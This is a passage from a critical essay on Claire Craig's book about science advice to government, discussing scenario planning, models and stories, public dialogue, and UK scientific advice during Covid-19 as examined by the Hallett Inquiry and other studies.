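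Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that assessing several scenarios for each risk would have taken more staff than she had. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that no government can foresee everything. But she thinks a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, which are both caused by coronaviruses. Her third recommendation is to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and to assess a wider range of scenarios and what might prevent each one. The 2022 risk assessment had already moved some way towards this. The UK government responded to her report by announcing a review of national resilience.

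None of this is a criticism of SAGE's work in 2011, when it used one scenario to answer one question over a few days. The planners relied on a single scenario for years to decide what the country would need in quite different kinds of emergency.

### Models and stories

Scenarios are one way to connect evidence about the past to decisions about the future. The third chapter covers others, including computer models and the government's Foresight programme. Craig developed some of these ideas in a later article for Apolitical, a website for public servants.

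In that article, Craig lists at least five uses of models:

1. predicting or forecasting;
2. explaining or exploring future scenarios;
3. understanding a theory;
4. illustrating or visualising a system;
5. providing an analogy.

The list is a useful check, because the same model can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A simple model of an epidemic may show clearly why cases rise so fast, but still be useless for forecasting how many beds a hospital will need in March. People confused these purposes when they took the reasonable worst case, a scenario meant for exploration, to be a forecast.

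Craig also argues that models "necessarily act as convening spaces". Building one brings together the people who supply the data and technical skill, the people who judge the assumptions, and the people whom the results will affect. They have to talk to each other, so the debate improves along with the evidence. This is surely sometimes true, but "necessarily" is too strong, because the people affected take part only if somebody invites them. Hallett found that officials in Scotland produced their own risk assessment in 2018 largely by replacing the population figures in the UK version with Scottish ones. The full UK scenario for pandemic influenza had only a short section on vulnerable groups.

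Craig observes that discussions of modelling tend to sound scientific, while people often regard work on "futures" as dangerously speculative. Anyone who talks openly about the future risks being accused of trying to predict the unpredictable. Craig responds that everybody makes assumptions about the future anyway, and can only choose whether to examine them. In her foreword to the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025), the current GCSA, Angela McLean, encourages officials to use futures methods in making policy.

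The more controversial part of the article is about stories. Craig quotes Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the Prime Minister, who had written that fields make huge progress when they move from stories and authority to experiments and quantitative models. He thought politics had mostly failed to make that move. Craig agrees that experiments and numbers are essential where they are possible, but disagrees with what she takes him to imply, that models are a proper source of evidence for decision-makers and stories are not.

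Craig argues that stories can complement models by drawing attention to one part of a complicated model, or of the system it describes. Stories can also be models themselves, in the sense of consistent descriptions of a real or possible world. They matter most in a crisis or a period of rapid change, when figures from the past are a poor guide. She cites the economist Robert Shiller, who has argued that popular stories move markets and that mapping them might help to anticipate a crash. She also extends an argument by the novelist Amitav Ghosh to policy, suggesting that politicians might have begun sooner to treat climate change as a social and ethical challenge, and not just a scientific dispute, if serious novelists had not left it to genre fiction. That may be right, but it is hard to test.

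Craig's favourite example is artificial intelligence. In the article she wrote for her publisher, she says that the Terminator picture beside coverage of the Royal Society's machine learning report frustrated her, but also made her curious about its purpose. She suggests that it might simply attract attention, carry some fear and loathing of future technology that could influence public opinion and then policy, or be a popular metaphor for global forces that nobody can stop. A minister and a scientist discussing AI should know which one applies, because each calls for a different reply. For example, more facts about machine learning would do little to help someone whose real worry is losing control over their life.

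The Royal Society followed this up with a 2018 report on the stories people tell about AI. Craig notes that extreme views of the technology go back at least as far as the myth of Icarus and persist today. The public debate about genetically modified crops persuaded her that a society has to argue about these views at the same time as it argues about gradual changes in particular jobs, such as truck driving. She writes that it would be comforting to study only the gradual changes.

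Craig is convincing that policymakers should pay attention to stories, but less clear about what stories are evidence of. The long life of tales about rebellious machines is good evidence about human fears but very little evidence about machines, since people were telling such stories long before anyone could build one. A story can also alert a planner to a possibility missing from the models, and one about a deadly virus other than influenza might have been useful in 2018. But a story can be internally consistent and still describe something that will never happen, whereas a forecasting model's errors can at least be measured.

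### Three uses of public dialogue

One way to find out what people think of a technology is to ask them at length. The fourth chapter covers structured public dialogue, in which organisers select groups of people with mixed backgrounds to meet scientists in several places, with expert preparation and facilitation throughout. Craig writes that, when done well, it is "time-consuming, expensive and invaluable".

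Craig describes three ways of hearing the public. In the first, scientists learn which questions people want answered, usually so that they can communicate better. Royal Society scientists who were preparing information about genetically modified crops were surprised to find that some people wanted to know whether food contains genes. Almost anything that was once alive contains them. In the second, organisers find out what people think before and after they have a chance to discuss the science. In the third, scientists and the public come up with new possibilities together, and researchers often leave with new questions to study.

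Craig reports that people usually approach a new technology with cautious optimism and then judge each application separately. They ask who is developing it and why, who will benefit, who bears the risk, and whether access will be fair. In the Royal Society's dialogue on machine learning, participants discussed the technology's possible effects on humanity as a whole, but also made quite different judgements about its uses in health, finance and education. According to Craig, dialogue shows that whether people want "a human in the loop", meaning a person involved whenever an AI system takes a decision, depends much more on the context than policymakers might assume.

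Craig says that a single dialogue does not usually aim for findings that apply to the whole population, yet she treats the pattern across many dialogues as general. If the dialogues share a bias, holding more of them would not remove it. People who agree to spend hours with friendly scientists may be more optimistic than other people, or may become so by the end.

Surveys avoid that problem, but their answers are shallower. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports on a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents. Attitudes again depended heavily on the use, with people far more positive about AI that assesses cancer risk than about driverless cars. But 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. The survey supports Craig's claim about context, and suggests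 that the caution deserves at least as much emphasis as the optimism.

Craig says public dialogue shows that voters might think differently if they had a chance to discuss the technical details, but that a few dozen participants cannot make a decision legitimate for everyone else. Decision-makers use it to challenge assumptions about what "the public" thinks and to frame a wider consultation. She considers the most robust form of engagement so far to be permanent institutions such as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research.

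### Does more information help?

Craig thinks that information on its own doesn't change people's minds, and that in many circumstances more of it drives groups further apart. She therefore thinks many scientists are mistaken to hope that disagreement will shrink once people have the facts. She imagines two people who differ slightly over whether humans are contributing to climate change. Each notices the evidence that suits them, explains away the rest and spends more time with people who agree with them, until the two disagree widely.

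Later research gives little support to the strong form of this claim. A "backfire effect" occurs when a correction makes someone believe the original error more firmly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for it in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with more than 10,000 participants and 52 political issues, and found no correction that reliably produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were inconvenient for their political side.

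That doesn't entirely refute Craig's example of the two people, because Wood and Porter showed their participants the corrections, whereas her pair choose what to read over many years. People can also accept a fact without changing their wider opinions. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that Donald Trump's supporters became more accurate after reading corrections of his claims but thought no less of him. So a scientist can reasonably expect information to make people's beliefs about the science more accurate, but not to settle the policy.

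Craig is more hopeful about discussion. She mentions experiments in which several small groups estimated the answer to a factual question better than the same number of people in one larger group. Joaquin Navajas, Mariano Sigman and colleagues published the main one in 2018 as *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then talked in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four group answers, from 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

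Craig's claim that small groups beat a larger group is slightly off, because the study compared small groups with people answering alone. The result still suggests that a government might learn more from several small panels working separately than from a mass survey, at least on questions of fact. However, advisers mostly face questions whose answers, unlike the height of the Eiffel Tower, nobody can look up afterwards.

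## The meeting between minister and scientist, the pandemic and the book's reception

### Two people in a room

The last chapter, *How to Ensure That When a Minister Meets a Nobel Laureate* (Craig, 2019), is about the meeting itself. In the abstract, Craig describes the minister and the scientist as individuals who also represent two old and complicated institutions, democracy and science. The minister is usually under pressure to act. The scientist risks their reputation by getting involved in policy, presumably because colleagues may think they have gone beyond the evidence or taken a side.

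Science and policy often run on different timetables. Science can be too slow for policy, as when a virus spreads faster than anyone can collect data on it, or too fast, as with IVF. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, but Parliament did not pass a law on fertility treatment until 1990.

Craig's remedy depends partly on a third person, the broker, who may not be in the room. The abstract calls the broker's work "thoughtful curation", which probably includes telling each side beforehand what the other needs. Craig adds that it is becoming easier for people to move between universities and government, or to work in both. The chapter cites few works, but one is a 2015 article by Christopher Whitty on what makes an academic paper useful for health policy. Whitty was co-chairing SAGE in 2020.

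Craig thinks the meeting also requires some empathy and respect on both sides, which is why Joe Biden's surprise at understanding Jane Lubchenco matters to her. In the article for her publisher, she argues that the quality of an exchange depends on the scientist's argument, the minister's question and what each person expects of the other. A minister who expects to understand nothing may not bother to ask a second question.

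In 1959 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist, complained that people in the arts and people in the sciences could barely talk to each other. Craig writes in the preface that discussion about science in public life has nothing to do with Snow's two cultures. In her view, there are many academic cultures, and anyone who wants only two categories should probably choose rationality and sentiment. Humans need both, and the difficulty is giving each a well-founded part in public decisions.

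Snow divided people into groups, whereas Craig's division is within each person. Scientists can be proud or frightened and ministers can reason, so neither can leave half of the work to the other. This improves on the usual picture of cool experts and emotional politicians. But Craig's division has no obvious place for values and priorities, which people can reason about but evidence can't settle. For example, Theresa May's concern for international policing when she banned khat was a reason, whether good or bad, rather than a sentiment.

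### When ministers like the advice

Covid-19 reached Britain about eighteen months after the book came out. The government already seemed to have what Craig recommends. Patrick Vallance, then the GCSA, and Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, regularly briefed the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, and spoke to each other several times a day. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Covid-19 Inquiry's report on core decision-making (Hallett, 2025), quotes Johnson's opinion that they "did an excellent job" of presenting the science. SAGE met 105 times in two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

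Yet Hallett summed up the four UK governments' response as "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling suggests that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000.

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war who had served on the official inquiry into the Iraq War, offered an early explanation in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid-19* (2020). He worries as much about advice that ministers are glad to get, because they then have little reason to question it, as about the more familiar problem of telling them something they don't want to hear. In 2002, policymakers took it for granted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons when they asked the Joint Intelligence Committee in July how Iraq might use them in a war, and in September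 how to turn the evidence into a public document.

Ministers welcomed SAGE's early advice on Covid too. On 25 February 2020 SAGE noted that measures like those in Wuhan and Hong Kong could bring the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, down to about 1. Its modelling group then described the choice between strict measures at once and a gradual approach as a "political decision" in a paper. SAGE nevertheless favoured gradual measures, largely because its members doubted that people would tolerate strict ones for long. Ministers accepted this advice, which gave them more time before they had to do serious damage to the economy. By 16 March SAGE had concluded from new data that the epidemic was further advanced than its members had thought, and the lockdown followed a week later.

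Freedman thinks ministers could have challenged the assumption about the public, since judging public mood is a politician's job and it was changing quickly in the first half of March. SAGE had also assumed that somebody else was protecting care homes. Closer questioning might have exposed that assumption in time to check it.

Craig's advice is limited here because empathy and respect help a minister to hear a scientist but don't make the minister argue back. Freedman proposes a remedy close to Craig's, more contact while the advice and the policy are still taking shape, but mainly so that ministers can interrogate their advisers.

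Freedman wrote within months of the lockdown, when he had SAGE's minutes but little record of what ministers had discussed. Later evidence mostly supports him. Two Commons committees suggested that politicians had been too wedded to SAGE's "fatalistic" early advice, according to the University of Bath's *Please follow the science (but not too much!)*. The BBC reported Vallance's admission that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the first wave precisely with measures short of a lockdown. Johnson did seek other opinions on 20 September 2020, when he met dissenting scientists, but by then many of his advisers wanted a second lockdown and he did not. He tested the advice when it was unwelcome, as Freedman describes.

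### Whose scientists?

Ministers said throughout that "the science" was guiding them. Cairney (2021), in *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, concludes that they meant "our scientists". Paul Cairney, a political scientist, compared the government's decisions with SAGE's minutes and papers from January to June 2020 and with what advisers told Commons committees. He sorts experts into four groups:

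- core insiders, such as Vallance and Whitty, whom ministers consult all the time;
- specialist insiders, such as the academics on SAGE, whom the government recruits for a particular subject;
- peripheral insiders, who try to work with the government but have little effect;
- outsiders, who criticise policy in public.

Insiders keep their place by following unwritten rules. They keep arguments in-house, ask for modest changes, avoid criticising ministers in public and accept defeats in the hope of winning later. Most scientists never learn these rules or don't want to follow them.

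Cairney found that ministers were not lagging behind their advisers before the lockdown. As late as 13 March, SAGE saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation. Independent SAGE, a rival group set up by the former GCSA David King, urged the government to eliminate the virus, without success. Outsiders did occasionally succeed. Trish Greenhalgh publicly criticised the government over face masks, but she also led an evidence review that contributed to a change of policy. From 15 June, passengers had to wear masks on public transport.

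Cairney's findings support Craig's belief that influence depends on relationships and on a craft that newcomers must learn. They also point to a drawback that the freely available parts of her book hardly mention. The trust that leads a minister to listen to one scientist also gives the minister a reason not to listen to others, and it may have little to do with who is right.

As Cairney recognises, the match between minutes and policy doesn't show who influenced whom. Advisers took account of what they thought ministers and the public would accept. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was not clear to him that such measures were politically acceptable. If he is right, the advice ministers followed was based partly on guesses about what they would accept.

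### Unclear questions and a missing broker

For *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?* (2022), Atkinson, Mableson and colleagues conducted 93 interviews with ten scientific advisers, beginning in February 2020. One adviser spoke to them every week or two until July 2021. The interviews therefore recorded opinions before anyone knew how events would turn out.

The advisers often couldn't find out what the government's goals were. One described policymakers asking "what should we do?", scientists asking what the policymakers wanted to achieve, and the conversation going "round and round in circles". Even the reasonable worst case was confusing, because the rules forbade modellers to assume any future change of policy, although policy would largely determine how bad the pandemic got. A couple of times, scientists worked through a weekend on an urgent question and the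 government announced its decision before they had finished.

Most of the ten preferred to reduce uncertainty about the facts rather than recommend policies, and some feared being blamed for ministers' choices. This fits the division of labour in Craig's second chapter fairly well, but by September 2020 some advisers had moved away from it and were writing one-page summaries to persuade the government to order a short "circuit breaker" lockdown.

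Ten advisers are a small group, more than half of the quotations come from one of them, and the researchers could not get interviews with ministers. But the Inquiry heard much the same from a larger number of witnesses. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural group, told Hallett that early requests were sometimes "unclear or vague". Vallance said that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support. Departments also went straight to SAGE's sub-groups with requests on nearly impossible deadlines. Rubin said the advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". Vallance and Whitty were careful not to report ministers' discussions back to SAGE, which protected its independence but left members unable to tell how their work had been used.

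Much of this is work for a broker, and for some months too little of it got done. Whitty told the Inquiry that an early clearing house, where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests, would have helped. In the summer of 2020 the Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce set up a better system. Angela McLean, who later became GCSA, worked to build relationships between the modellers and the government, and arranged for two modellers to join the Taskforce part-time. From December the head of the Taskforce attended SAGE. One of Atkinson and Mableson's interviewees thought things got much better around then. This is the best evidence from the pandemic for Craig's last chapter, though so much else was changing that nobody can isolate the effect of better brokering.

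Closer contact did not guarantee that ministers understood what they heard. In his private evening notes, Vallance described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" in a meeting about schools in May 2020, and in July as unable to grasp doubling times (how long an epidemic takes to double in size). A tired adviser's notes are not a fair measure of Johnson's intelligence, and Vallance doubted that he was unusual among prime ministers. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material.

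Johnson thought his advisers had presented the science very well. A minister can evidently be happy with an explanation and still not retain it. Craig's test of success is therefore rather too easy to pass, since it requires only that ministers no longer be surprised to find a scientist comprehensible. Asking the minister to explain the point back would be a more useful test.

The Inquiry also considered whether SAGE should give ministers a single agreed view. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who worked with the modelling group, said that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus and so steered ministers towards a limited set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued in effect that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask Whitty or Vallance which to believe and end up relying on one person. On balance, Hallett sided with consensus, but she found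 that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally included a rating of the group's confidence. She wants future advice to explain uncertainty more fully and include a menu of options, which would bring SAGE closer to being an honest broker.

The centre of government had too little empathy and respect. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports the Inquiry's finding that a toxic and chaotic culture there made advice and decision-making "more difficult than it had to be". Most of the blame went to Johnson and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings. By contrast, the Inquiry praised the way the scientific advisers worked with one another. These findings support Craig's advice about behaviour, mainly by showing what happened when people ignored it.

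### Whether advisers should speak out

Susan Michie, a psychologist who took part in SAGE and its behavioural group, wants advisers to be less discreet. Michie, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, argue that at critical times the government's policies did not take adequate account of the evidence, while scientists were blamed. According to Atkinson, in *When should scientists rock the boat?*, they want advisers to have more independence, more contact with the public and the freedom to criticise politicians who misuse evidence. They wish Whitty and Vallance had spoken out when ministers broke the lockdown rules. Michie (2024), in *Reflections on UK science–policy relationships in the light of Covid-19*, asks whether scientists have a social responsibility to challenge politicians whose statements or behaviour go against the evidence.

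Atkinson, a former civil servant in the Department of Health, largely agrees with Michie about how things ought to be. But he thinks that an adviser who criticises ministers in public will lose their confidence, and that the adviser's later advice will then have no effect. He describes the insider's position as a bargain, at worst a Faustian one, in which the minister listens and the scientist keeps quiet. Little advice from outsiders made any difference during the pandemic, so he expects a scientist who speaks out to lose a great deal.

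Craig's emphasis on mutual respect puts her nearer to Atkinson but offers little guidance to an adviser who respects the minister's office but not what the minister is doing with it. The weakness of Atkinson's bargain is that the public isn't a party to it. If the adviser stays silent while a minister misdescribes the science, people may reasonably take the silence for agreement.

Advisers can explain their advice in public without attacking anyone. The official inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, recommended that they do so, and wanted chief scientific advisers to be independent and free to tell the media what they had advised. In 1990, according to an article about David King in Prospect, a minister had tried to reassure the public about British beef by feeding his daughter a burger on television. Six years later, scientists linked a new human brain disease to BSE. Publishing the advice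 partly serves the same purpose. Freedman points out that since SAGE began to release its papers and minutes, anyone can see whether ministers have wilfully disregarded its advice. Michie would probably not be satisfied with this, because publishing minutes doesn't ensure that anyone objects when a minister breaks the rules.

Publishing SAGE's advice helped less than it might have, because the government published so little of its other advice. In a summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry says that the economic and social advice was much less transparent. Together with constant talk of "following the science", this gave people the misleading impression that SAGE's advice alone lay behind the decisions. The Inquiry thinks this impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts received. Craig had warned scientists about the risk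 to their reputations, but some also faced risks to their safety.

Hallett therefore recommended that governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice during a major emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The UK Government (2026) responded that SAGE's papers and minutes would be published "as and when appropriate" and left the government of the day to weigh the risks. It made no specific commitment to publish economic advice, but promised to review the terms and support for SAGE's participants by 2027 and to improve how it chooses experts.

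### Reception

Freedman, Cairney and the others wrote about the pandemic rather than in response to Craig. Cairney thanks her for comments on a draft, but neither his article nor the one by Atkinson, Mableson and colleagues cites her book.

Reviews of the book seem to be scarce. The notice in *Hikama*, *كيف تستمع الحكومة للعلماء؟*, summarises the chapters over two pages and offers no criticism. Its paragraph on the last chapter lists trust, mutual respect and a rational outlook as conditions for a good meeting, but omits Craig's argument that people need sentiment as well as rationality.

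The most informative reaction comes from Mahlet Zimeta, a philosopher and technology policy adviser. In Five Books' *Books by Claire Craig*, she recommends the book in a list on technological utopias and dystopias, alongside works by Nietzsche and the critic Fredric Jameson. Zimeta says it helped her stop thinking like an academic with ideals about politics. She took from Craig the idea that a problem reaches the government only when nobody else has been able to solve it. Markets and companies have already dealt with anything they could profit from, so policymakers should expect to look for the "least worst" outcome and to fail some people whatever they do.

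As a general rule this is too gloomy, since governments have built sewers and helped to eradicate smallpox. But it is close to the change Craig hoped to make in scientists' expectations, and Zimeta is the kind of reader she had in mind. We can't tell from one recommendation how many others there have been.

Craig has since continued to pursue the use of stories in policy, the least conventional part of the book, first in the article for Apolitical and then in the work on evidence synthesis with Tasker and Dillon.
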